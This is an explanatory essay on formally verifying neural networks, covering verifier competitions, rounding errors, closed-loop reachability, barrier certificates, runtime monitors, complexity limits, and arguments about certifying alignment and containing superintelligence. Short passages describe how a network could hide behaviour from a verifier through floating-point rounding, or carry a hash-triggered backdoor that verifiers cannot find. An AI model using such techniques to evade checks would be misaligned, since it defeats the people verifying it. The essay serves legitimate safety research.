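Certified training applies to neural networks Dijkstra's advice that programmers build systems whose structure permits a proof. At each step, the training program computes bounds on the network's output over a small box of inputs around a training image, then adjusts the weights so that even the worst value within those bounds gives the right label. Simple bounds are far too loose to prove anything about an ordinary network, but training against them produces a network for which they are much tighter.

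Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained by a current method of this type. α,β-CROWN tried to prove local robustness for 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each:

| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal width | 84% | 66% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85% | 60% | 14% |
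| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal width | 57% | 35% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 58% | 35% | 1% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal width | 41% | 28% | 2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 42% | 28% | 4% |

CIFAR-10 is an easy test in which networks sort small photographs into ten categories, and ordinary training reaches accuracies above 95 per cent. Networks trained to allow proofs for changes of up to 2/255 make more than twice as many mistakes. When the limit is raised to 8/255, a change a person would still barely notice, the networks misclassify more than 40 per cent of images and proofs cover only about a third, which few companies would accept in a product.

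The verifier completed fewer proofs for the wide 2/255 network than for the normal one, but left twice as many images undecided. If all of those were robust and correctly labelled, the wide network's score would rise to almost 75 per cent, compared with almost 73 for the normal one. The wide network may be more robust, and the verifier may be too slow to show it. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts ran out of time. At 1,000 seconds each, these would have taken one machine almost 35 days.

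Sixty instances from these networks, chosen to include many hard ones, became part of the 2026 competition. The winner decided 38 of them.

### When verifiers are wrong

The organisers of VNN-COMP usually don't know in advance whether a property holds. When two tools disagree, the organisers accept the claim that the property fails only if the tool making it supplies a counterexample that works. If every tool misses the counterexample, a tool's false claim to have proved the property goes unnoticed.

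In 2026 the organisers still recorded wrong answers or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools. Agate had the most, with 955, which its developer attributes at least partly to a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none and decided 3,108 instances. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

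Some errors come from software the verifier relies on. The verifier Marabou wrongly reported that properties of vision transformers held, according to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). Marabou had passed the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program that can report that no counterexample exists when there is one. A rival team discovered the error.

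Sampling produces a different kind of error. The tool SobolBox reports that a property holds if it finds no violation among well-chosen samples and nearby points. Its developer describes such answers as unsound. In 2025, it reported that 816 of the 1,080 sentence properties held. Under one of that year's two scoring rules, the organisers counted 403 of those answers as wrong.

### Real numbers and machine numbers

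The two scoring rules were necessary because computers round numbers. Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but an actual network usually runs on numbers of 32 bits or fewer. These keep at most about seven significant digits, so each operation can introduce a small error. Even the order of additions can change the result, and different graphics cards add in different orders.

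A network with a single unit shows how large the gap can be:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(x + 100{,}000{,}000), \quad y = h - 100{,}000{,}000$$

Suppose a network computes $y$ by adding 100,000,000 to $x$ and then subtracting it again, where $x$ is between −1 and 1. In exact arithmetic, $y = x$. With 32-bit numbers, the computer rounds $x + 100{,}000{,}000$ to 100,000,000, because near that size it can represent only multiples of 8, so $y = 0$ for every $x$. A verifier using real numbers could correctly prove that $y$ is at least 0.5 whenever $x$ is, yet on the machine the property would fail for every such $x$. Training is unlikely to produce a case this extreme by accident, but someone who wanted to hide a behaviour from a verifier could build it in.

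In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the results twice, counting 62 wrong answers across all tools when they required counterexamples to work exactly on their own machine, and 495 when they allowed an error of one millionth.

Under the strict rule, two tools earned points for wrong answers on SoundnessBench, whose designers hid a counterexample in each of its 50 instances. NeuralSAT reported that 12 of these false properties held, and CORA reported that 18 did. Both tools lost points for these answers under the tolerant rule.

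Tolerance also causes problems, because a property can be true as written but false once the permitted region grows by a millionth. Two tools with opposite answers could then both be right. For 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly, and ran the network with a fixed version of one program. If the output missed the condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample kept its points, but the counterexample did not count against tools that had claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference program also rounds.

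The organisers eventually want to require a certificate for every claim that a property holds. For branch and bound, the certificate could be the list of cases with the bounds that prove the property in each, which a much simpler program could check. This would catch bugs in the verifier, but it would not account for the difference between real numbers and machine numbers unless the checker also allowed for rounding.

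One way to close that gap is to prove a property with a margin larger than the rounding error. In the example with two units, $y$ never exceeds 2 and rounding changes it by less than a millionth, so the claim that $y \le 3$ also holds on any ordinary computer. Larger networks need a careful bound on the accumulated error. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in both years, say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on a normal processor, but in 2026 they did not make that claim for the graphics card it uses for large networks.

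## Can a machine steered by a neural network be verified over time?

The ACAS Xu proofs cover one piece of advice at a time. In flight, the system gives new advice every second, and each turn changes the positions and angles that the network receives next. Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop. If $x_t$ is the machine's state at step $t$, the network $\pi$ chooses an action and the laws of motion $f$ determine the next state:

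$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \pi(x_t))$$

One of the ten ACAS Xu properties requires the network to advise a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, point out that satisfying such a property does not guarantee the aircraft will miss each other. That also depends on how the drone responds to the advice and whether the advice changes a few seconds later.

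### Pushing a set of states forward

Reachability analysis starts with a set that contains every state the machine could start in. A tool uses this set to compute another that contains every state the machine could be in one step later, then repeats the process for each following step. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the machine is safe for as many steps as the analysis covers.

The exact sets of reachable states are usually too complicated to compute, so tools enclose them in simpler shapes such as boxes. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compute each box by applying bound propagation to the network and the laws of motion together. The method is sound, but the boxes also contain states the machine can't reach, so an overlap with an unsafe region is inconclusive, as Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026)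 stress in *Closing the Loop*.

The excess can grow quickly. Suppose a drone tries to hover at a fixed height and starts with an error $x$ between −1 and 1 metres. Every second, a network with two ReLU units computes a correction:

$$u = \tfrac{1}{2}\text{ReLU}(-x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\text{ReLU}(x) = -\tfrac{x}{2}$$

The new error is $x + u$, which is half the old one. But a tool that analyses the network separately from the drone uses only the ranges of $x$ (−1 to 1) and $u$ (−0.5 to 0.5), so it can only bound the new error between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps, its bounds reach almost 58 metres in each direction, while the true error is less than a millimetre.

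A tool that tracks how $u$ depends on $x$ avoids this problem, but the shape of the enclosure can cause another. If each step rotates the set of states by 45 degrees and the tool then encloses the result in an upright box, each box is about 1.4 times as wide as the last. After eight steps, a square set of states is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the set. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, attributes the rapidly compounding errors of many combined analyses to this "wrapping effect".

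Tools can reduce the excess by using more flexible shapes or splitting the starting set into smaller pieces, though the number of pieces again grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Twelve machines, four tools

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the results of a friendly competition in which four tools attempted 12 problems of this kind. The machines have between two and 12 state variables, and their networks have at most a thousand units. The specifications cover periods from under a second to 40 seconds. These seven problems show the range of outcomes:

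| Machine | State variables | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with cruise control | 6 | 5 s | All four tools verified it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 10 s | Three tools verified it, in 7 to 11 seconds |
| Double pendulum (less robust controller) | 4 | 1 s | Two tools verified it, in 67 and 825 seconds |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Two tools verified it, in 33 and 3,466 seconds |
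| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | One tool verified it, for a smaller starting set |
| Docking spacecraft | 4 | 40 s | No tool verified it |

For the quadrotor, the slower of the two successful tools split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. A third tool, JuliaReach, could prove the specification only after its developers narrowed the range of each of six starting variables by a factor of 100, leaving a trillionth of the original volume.

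The number of variables does not explain the failures at the bottom of the table. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds take 500 steps, and each step can add to the over-estimate. The spacecraft has simple laws of motion, but its speed limit depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear rule for the failure. In simulations the spacecraft appears stable, but the computed enclosure "explodes over time".

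Even the successful proofs are narrow. The cruise control proof covers only the case where the car ahead suddenly slows down and each car's starting speed varies by less than one per cent. In a vertical collision avoidance problem, the pilot may choose among several accelerations at each step, but the tools that attempted it followed one fixed rule for choosing, such as always taking the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. That acceleration may not be the most dangerous choice over ten seconds.

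The result also depends on how a tool models the control loop. Three tools verified a single pendulum whose controller updates its output 20 times a second. The fourth, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, and in that model the pendulum violates its specification.

Training a controller on whole sets of states can make it much easier to verify. In one problem, a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal. The tool CORA needed 2.3 seconds to verify a controller trained this way and 412 seconds to verify one with ordinary training.

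The tools verified essentially the same problems as in 2025, though some were faster. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues introduced a newer tool, CLIPPER, which makes some progress by splitting the set of states at later steps as well as at the start. They tested it on versions of the problems in which time advances in fixed steps. It proved six of the eight specifications that hold, one more than CORA, but still failed on the quadrotor and the spacecraft.

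### Working backwards from a collision

ACAS Xu has to work for every heading and a wide range of speeds, so its set of starting states is enormous. Bak and Tran avoided enclosing the networks' outputs by changing the system slightly so that its software rounds the state to a grid before running the network. Each grid cell spans 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. Every state in a cell gets the same advice, which a program can find by running the network once, whatever the network's size or structure.

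They then worked backwards from collisions, much as retrograde analysis works backwards from checkmates. They defined a near collision as any state in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They divided these states into 1,267,200 pieces, one for each combination of 4 position cells, 11 ranges for the drone's speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 headings, 5 previous advisories and 2 kinds of vertical movement.

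For each piece, the program traces the flight back one second under the piece's advisory. The equations of motion are linear while the rate of turn is constant, so it can compute the earlier states exactly. It then runs the networks on every grid cell that these states touch and keeps only the cells where a network gives that advisory. It repeats both steps on what remains. If nothing remains, no encounter leads to that near collision. If the program reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found an encounter that ends in a near collision.

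The search needs only the single backward rule of a model checker, because the intruder flies straight and the networks determine how the drone responds. Unlike a chess tablebase, the search works with pieces of the state space that each contain infinitely many states. When the program moves a piece back one second, the piece usually overlaps several cells, and the program has to split it wherever the networks' advice differs.

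Bak and Tran set out to prove the system safe, but their search found near collisions within a minute. They replayed these encounters without rounding, using the original networks, which pass most of their single-decision checks, and the near collisions still happened.

In one encounter, an intruder approached from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the drone flew at 114. The drone had already left the intruder's path, but the system's advice steered it back over the next minute. Without that advice, the aircraft would have missed each other. In another, the system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the drone was too slow to get clear. A third encounter lasted 159 seconds. Shortly before the near collision, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Those two numbers describe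 the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

All this happened with perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed at once, and an intruder that never changed speed or direction. These favourable assumptions make the failures more convincing, since the system should at least work in ideal conditions, but they would weaken any proof of safety.

Bak and Tran obtained a proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, the program checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof applies only to the version with rounding, but a manufacturer could make it apply to the real product by including the rounding step, probably with a small loss in performance. At slightly lower speeds, even a proof of this kind was impossible, because the search found a near collision for the original networks with the drone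 flying at 964 feet per second.

Random simulation found some failures but missed the extreme ones. With both aircraft at the same height, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced 17 near collisions on average. In 150 million encounters, no near collision occurred with the drone flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found one at 882 feet per second.

### Certificates without a time limit

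A proof that covers the next five seconds is of limited use for a car that drives for hours. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, argue that the safety of cruise control must not depend on the length of the trip. An invariant removes the time limit, and control engineers often express one as a barrier function, which assigns a number $B(x)$ to every state. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) give the conditions in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*. In the simplest version, there must be three numbers $\gamma \le \delta < \eta$ such that:

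- $B(x) \le \gamma$ in every starting state;
- $B(x) \ge \eta$ in every unsafe state;
- if $B(x) \le \delta$, then $B$ is still at most $\delta$ after one more step, whatever disturbance occurs.

By induction, $B$ never rises above $\delta$, so the machine never reaches an unsafe state.

Suppose wind can now push the hovering drone up or down by at most 1 metre each second. The drone starts within 1 metre of its target height, and an error of 3 metres or more is unsafe. Let $B(x) = |x|$, with $\gamma = 1$, $\delta = 2$ and $\eta = 3$. If the error is at most 2 metres, the controller halves it to at most 1, and the wind adds at most 1, so the error is again at most 2. This proves the drone is safe forever. With $\delta = 1.5$ the last condition would fail, because an error of 1.5 metres can become 1.75. The drone is just as safe, so a failed check may only mean that somebody chose the wrong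 certificate.

A Lyapunov function proves that a machine settles at a target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step until the machine gets there. The drone's error $|x|$ is a Lyapunov function in still air, because it halves each second, but not in wind, where a gust can push the drone away from the target.

For more complicated machines, researchers often train a second network as the certificate. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to train the network to meet the conditions on sampled states and then verify it over the whole state space. If a verifier finds a state where a condition fails, researchers can add that state to the training data and try again. The cersyve networks in VNN-COMP were certificates of this kind.

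Li and colleagues check a learned certificate by combining the laws of motion, the controller and the certificate into one function whose sign shows whether the condition holds. α,β-CROWN then uses branch and bound to check this function over a box of states. The last barrier condition applies only where $B(x) \le \delta$, so the verifier has to show that each state in the box either has $B(x) > \delta$ or leads to a state where $B \le \delta$.

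Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, call this check the computational bottleneck. They verified six learned certificates, each a network with two or three hidden layers of at most 256 units. The easiest took 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 seconds using an older kind of solver. The hardest took 36 minutes and required examining three million regions. The method split regions mostly where the certificate was close to zero or only just met its condition.

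Alavi and colleagues certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables, far more than any machine in ARCH-COMP. Their method requires the system to be monotone, meaning that raising any variable now never lowers any variable later. In a monotone traffic model, for example, extra cars on one road never lead to fewer cars elsewhere. If higher values are also more dangerous, the top corner of a box of states leads to the worst next state, so one simulation from that corner can replace an analysis of the whole box.

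Many machines are not monotone. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the larger system can behave in ways the original can't, so it may have no certificate even when the original is safe.

### A monitor and a fallback

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and instead prove properties of a small program, called a monitor, that checks each of the network's actions. If an action would leave the machine without a safe way out, the monitor blocks it and a simple fallback controller takes over. In an example from Teuber and colleagues, a car follows another that drives at constant speed, and the fallback is to brake.

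Let $p$ be the gap between the cars, $v$ the speed at which it is closing and $b$ the strongest available braking. Braking from closing speed $v$ uses up a distance of $v^2/(2b)$, so the invariant is that $p$ is larger than this. If the network chooses a new acceleration every $T$ seconds, the monitor can allow an acceleration $a$ of zero or more only if the invariant will still hold at the next choice:

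$$p - vT - \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 > \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2b}$$

Suppose the gap is 25 metres and closing at 10 metres per second, the car can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the network acts once a second. If the car keeps its speed, after a second the gap will be 15 metres and the braking distance 10, so the monitor allows this. If it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the gap will be 14 metres and the braking distance 14.4, so the monitor blocks the action and the car brakes. Braking always keeps the gap at least as long as the braking distance, because both shrink by the same amount. The proof does not depend on the network, so it holds for any network, including an untrained one.

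Teuber and colleagues also use such conditions before the car is on the road. They take a control strategy already proved safe, automatically derive the monitor's condition from it, and verify that the network satisfies this condition in every state covered by the invariant. They can then prove safety over unlimited time by checking single decisions, and the monitor would never have to intervene. Because the condition contains a squared speed and most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, the team had to develop a way to divide the problem into linear pieces. For a vertical collision-avoidance system, they proved some scenarios safe for unlimited time and listed the regions with counterexamples in others.

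A monitor is only as reliable as its model of the dynamics. If the car ahead brakes, a gap that passed the test may be too short, and on ice the real value of $b$ is lower than the one in the proof. The monitor also needs correct values for the gap and the speed. If another neural network estimates them from camera images, its errors can cause the monitor to approve an unsafe action.

The machine must also always be able to reach a safe state. A car can slow to match the speed of the car ahead, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air. Bak and Tran note that no advice can guarantee safety against a faster intruder that manoeuvres to cause a collision. To find the states from which an aircraft can still avoid a collision, engineers have to solve the two-player version of the problem, with the intruder as the opponent, which is much harder than calculating a braking distance.

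## Do hardness and undecidability theorems rule out complete verification of AI?

Verifiers still fail on some small image classifiers, and none of the control tools could verify the docking spacecraft. Better tools may fix these failures, but theorems in complexity theory limit what any tool can do. The theorems are correct, but each makes assumptions about the system, its inputs and its arithmetic that real systems often don't meet. They therefore don't prove that nobody will ever verify an advanced AI system, though people sometimes cite them as proof.

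### Finding a violation in a ReLU network

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) states that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets one list of linear conditions and produces an output that meets a second list. If the second list describes a bad output, a "yes" answer means that the network can violate its specification.

The question is in NP because every "yes" answer has a short certificate, the on-off pattern of the units for the bad input. Fixing that pattern leaves only linear formulas to check.

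To show that the question is NP-hard, researchers translate 3-SAT problems into networks. Suppose each input is 0 or 1, standing for "no" or "yes". Then $1 - x$ expresses "not $x$". A condition that at least one of $a$, $b$ and $c$ is true becomes

$$\text{ReLU}(a + b + c) - \text{ReLU}(a + b + c - 1),$$

which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. If there are $m$ conditions with values $c_1$ to $c_m$, then $\text{ReLU}(c_1 + \dots + c_m - (m - 1))$ is 1 only if they all hold. Finally, $\tfrac{1}{2} - \text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2}) - \text{ReLU}(\tfrac{1}{2} - x)$ is 0 when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be 0 rules out fractions. The finished network can output 1 only if the 3-SAT problem has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem fast.

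Sälzer and Lange gave a full proof in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) and showed that the problem remains NP-hard for single-layer networks. Their expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), adds a bound on how many digits a counterexample can need, which the earlier argument lacked.

Proving that a network has no violation is coNP-complete, because it is the complement of finding a violation, which is NP-complete. Unless NP and coNP are equal, some networks satisfy their specifications but have no short proof that they do. Calculating the exact share of inputs that violate a rule is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT problem, according to *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

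All this rules out a fast general method only if P and NP are different. Aaronson reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November 2026. The conjecture concerns calculations built from additions and multiplications, and theorists had regarded it since the late 1970s as a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on 28 November, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026). On the same day, Basu and Sabin reported talk of unpublished results in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (2026). If P equaled NP, an efficient algorithm could both find violations and prove their absence, though "efficient" in this sense can still be far too slow to use.

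### Why the exact question matters

Real networks are quantised, meaning they run on numbers of limited length, often only 8 bits. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard if specifications can refer to individual bits. They concluded that quantised networks are harder to verify than idealised networks that use exact arithmetic.

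Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, think people have widely misunderstood this result. The proof takes the length of the numbers as a separate input, written in binary. Twenty binary digits can then specify numbers a million bits long, so a short problem can describe an enormous calculation. If the weights are already stored in the short format, as on a real chip, the problem is only NP-complete, even with specifications about individual bits. With linear specifications, it is NP-complete in every version Alsmann and colleagues considered.

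Verification also becomes harder when it must cover a system's behaviour over time. A circuit or protocol with $n$ bits of state may take up to $2^n$ steps to reach an unsafe state, so a counterexample can be too long to write down. But a carefully organised search needs to store only a small part of the path at once, so the model-checking problem is in PSPACE. It is PSPACE-complete if the system is described by its components instead of a list of its states.

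Adding an opponent makes the problem even harder. Deciding who wins at chess or checkers, generalized to boards of any size, is EXPTIME-complete if no rule ends long games early, so every algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. Unlike the hardness of ReLU verification, this result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture.

### Rice's theorem

Undecidable problems fall outside all these classes. One example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops. Suppose an algorithm H could always do this correctly. Somebody could then write a program D that reads the code of any program, uses H to determine whether that program would stop if given its own code, and does the opposite, running forever if the program would stop and stopping if it would run forever. Given its own code, D would stop exactly if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction,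 so H can't exist.

Rice's theorem extends this to almost everything people might want to know about a program's behaviour. It covers properties that depend only on which answer, if any, a program gives to each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M, discards the result and then answers "yes" to every input. If M stops, the new program violates the property "never answers yes". If M runs forever, the new program never answers, so it satisfies the property. An algorithm that could decide this property for every program would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. The same argument works for other properties of a program's answers if the last step, answering "yes", is replaced with a program that satisfies the property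 when a program that never answers would violate it, or vice versa.

The theorem assumes that programs have unlimited time and memory. Anyone can decide whether a program answers "yes" to a given input within a thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps.

### Networks that read texts of any length

An ordinary ReLU network has a fixed number of inputs and always finishes its computation. Networks that process text can, in theory, read inputs of any length. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network, whether some text makes it give a positive answer.

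The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so a single number in the network's memory can have unlimited digits. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that on a real machine, a memory of $D$ numbers with $k$ bits each has only $2^{kD}$ possible states. The network is then a finite transition system, so the question is decidable.

Transformers, which power most language models, use layers of attention to combine information from different parts of a text. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that the same question is undecidable for transformers with just two attention layers, even if they ignore word order. Such a transformer can count how often each word occurs and test whether the counts solve a polynomial equation. Some text therefore makes it answer "yes" exactly when the equation has a solution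 in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide whether such a solution exists for every equation.

The question becomes decidable again if text length or numerical precision is limited. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) shows that it is NP-complete for texts up to a given length, if running time is measured against that length. For texts of any length, with numbers stored in a fixed number of bits, it is at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates of up to exponential length.

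Bergsträßer and colleagues studied transformers with simpler attention, in which each position takes information from only one other position. For these transformers the question is EXPSPACE-complete, so answering it can require exponential memory. Their proof uses transformers whose size grows only as a power of $n$ but whose shortest accepted text has at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols. For $n = 10$ that is more than $10^{308}$ symbols, so a violation that appears only in a text this long could never occur in practice.

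Language models can also write out intermediate steps and read them back. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proved that transformers with unlimited room for such steps can carry out any computation. Rice's theorem then applies to them.

### Why checkers was solved first

The following table lists these results, along with one about machines controlled by neural networks from *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020).

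| Question | Assumptions | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Can a ReLU network break a linear rule? | Exact or fixed-length numbers | NP-complete |
| Can a transformer accept any text up to a given length? | Cost measured against that length | NP-complete |
| Can a ReLU network break a rule about bits? | Fixed-point numbers, with their length given separately in binary | PSPACE-complete |
| Can a circuit or protocol reach an unsafe state? | Described by its components | PSPACE-complete |
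| Who wins at chess or checkers? | Boards of any size | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can a transformer accept any text at all? | Attention to one position at a time | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Can a recurrent network or an ordinary transformer accept any text at all? | Exact arithmetic | Undecidable |
| Can a machine steered by a network reach an unsafe state? | Non-linear laws of motion | Undecidable |
| Does a program have a given behavioural property? | Unlimited time and memory | Undecidable |

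The table is a poor guide to what people have managed to verify. Checkers belongs to a harder class than ReLU verification, yet Schaeffer's team solved it in 2007. Engineers routinely solve PSPACE-complete problems when they check circuits. But in 2026 the best neural network verifier left a fifth of the competition's problems about CIFAR-100 photographs undecided.

A complexity class describes how the computation needed in the worst case grows with the size of the problem. Even if that growth is exponential, a problem of a particular size is manageable if the exponent is small enough. Checkers players only care about one size of board, which has $5 \times 10^{20}$ positions. A network with a thousand units can have up to $2^{1000}$ on-off patterns, or about $10^{301}$.

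Structure can matter more than size. Chan and colleagues checked a model of TCAS II with about $10^{65}$ states in minutes because its states formed regular sets. The undecidable problem about controlled machines also has many solvable cases, including most of the machines in ARCH-COMP. We can't infer from a problem's class how often its hard cases come up.

### The trilemma

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) uses hardness results to argue that nobody can certify an AI system as aligned over an unlimited range of inputs. Agarwal requires that a certification procedure never pass a misaligned system, never reject an aligned one, and finish in a time bounded by a fixed power of the system's size. The paper's trilemma is that a procedure can meet any two of these requirements but not all three.

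A complete verifier meets the first two for linear rules over a bounded range, but it may take exponential time. Bound propagation is fast and never passes a bad network, but it leaves some good ones undecided. A test score is also fast and passes every system that scores well, but a high score doesn't guarantee alignment.

Agarwal gives two reasons why no procedure can meet all three. One is that deciding whether a system is aligned is NP-hard for ReLU networks and, by Rice's theorem, undecidable for systems that can run any program. If P and NP differ, the NP-hardness result rules out a fast procedure that is right about every such network. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models have limited context and precision, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

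The other reason is that a fast procedure can try only finitely many inputs. Agarwal illustrates this with a system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold $\theta$. The system counts as aligned if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. An aligned system with a threshold of 0.04 and a misaligned one with a threshold of 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a tester who tries none of those inputs can't tell the systems apart.

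This argument works against a tester who can only run the system. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, and a verifier that can read $\theta$ only has to compare it with 0.05. That check is instant and always correct, so the example meets all three requirements. If P equalled NP, an algorithm could also analyse a ReLU network's weights to decide efficiently whether it meets a given linear specification over infinitely many inputs, contrary to Agarwal's claim that this barrier would remain.

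The paper's experiment has the same problem. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units to keep its output at or above 0.5 throughout a square. Simple interval bounds proved this for regions covering up to 49 per cent of the square, but not for regions covering 64 per cent or more. The 32 units cut the square into at most 529 pieces, so a complete verifier could check them all and quickly return a proof or a counterexample. Agarwal nevertheless presents the failure on the whole square as a gap that the theorem guarantees.

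The second argument therefore shows a limit of testing, and Agarwal's practical advice is still reasonable. People who make a safety claim should say which of the three requirements they have given up and what the guarantee does and does not cover.

### Can a superintelligence be contained?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues made a related argument in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). If a program is written to run an arbitrary second program and then harm people, it causes harm only if the second program stops. No algorithm can therefore decide for every program whether it will cause harm. Since a superintelligence could run any program, they concluded that nobody could guarantee its containment.

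One weakness of this argument is that real computers have finite memory. A laptop with 16 gigabytes has at most about $2^{137{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ memory states. If a program running alone in that memory takes more steps than there are states without stopping, it must have repeated a state, so it will run forever. The halting problem for such a machine is therefore decidable, as is every question about a fixed network with inputs of bounded length. This refutes the claim that verification is impossible in principle, but it doesn't help in practice because the computation would take far too long.

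Containing a program doesn't require predicting what it will do. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever try to write to a forbidden file, but the seL4 team proved that their kernel lets a program change only what its capabilities allow, whatever the program is. The proof is about the kernel, which engineers can study in advance.

The kernel can block only actions that it can recognise. It can stop a program from opening a file, but it can't determine whether a message that the program is allowed to send will persuade somebody to do something dangerous. Nobody has a precise specification of "harm" to check, even for a single short message, so this difficulty has little to do with the halting problem.

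### Designing a system so that a proof exists

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who advocates AI systems with provable safety properties, has a broader reply to arguments from the halting problem. He argues that nobody needs a method that works for every program, because engineers can design their own programs to be verifiable.

Programmers have long restricted programs on a small scale to make them verifiable. If a programming language allows only loops whose number of iterations is fixed in advance, every program in it stops. A checker can also reject any program that comes without a correct proof. The checker is sound and fast, and whoever writes the program has to find the proof.

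Such a checker will reject some safe programs, and for some of them no proof of safety exists. Suppose every program that never answers "yes" had a proof that it never does. An algorithm could then run any program on more and more inputs while checking all possible proofs one by one. It would eventually find either a "yes" or a proof, and so decide a question that is undecidable by Rice's theorem. But rejecting safe programs is acceptable as long as the checker accepts one that can do the required task. Agarwal's requirement that the checker never reject an aligned system is much stronger than most engineers need.

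Omohundro's reply is weaker for neural networks, because training sets their weights. Certified training is the closest equivalent, and so far it makes image classifiers much less accurate. Developers may also prefer a more capable network without a proof to a less capable one with a proof.

Hardness results matter most when somebody deliberately creates a hard case. The translation from 3-SAT works for other logical circuits too, including cryptographic hash functions, which scramble an input in a way that nobody knows how to reverse. Somebody could build a ReLU network that misbehaves only if the hash of its input equals a particular value. To find the trigger, a verifier would have to reverse the hash function. An inspector could still reject any network for which the verifier doesn't reach an answer within a day, but developers would then have to make their networks easy enough to verify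 in that time.

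## What can be proved about a large language model?

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Software then turns the scores into probabilities and picks the next token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{1{,}000}$, or $10^{5{,}000}$, different prompts of 1,000 tokens, so no computer will ever test more than a negligible share of them.

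The proofs about open-source libraries cover far more inputs than a language model can receive, so the number of inputs is not the obstacle. Those proofs could rely on loops that programmers had written to treat every byte in the same way. A language model's weights come from training, and somebody has to find any similar regularities in them before a proof can use them. The properties people worry about most also lack a precise statement to prove.

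### Understanding a model shortens the proof

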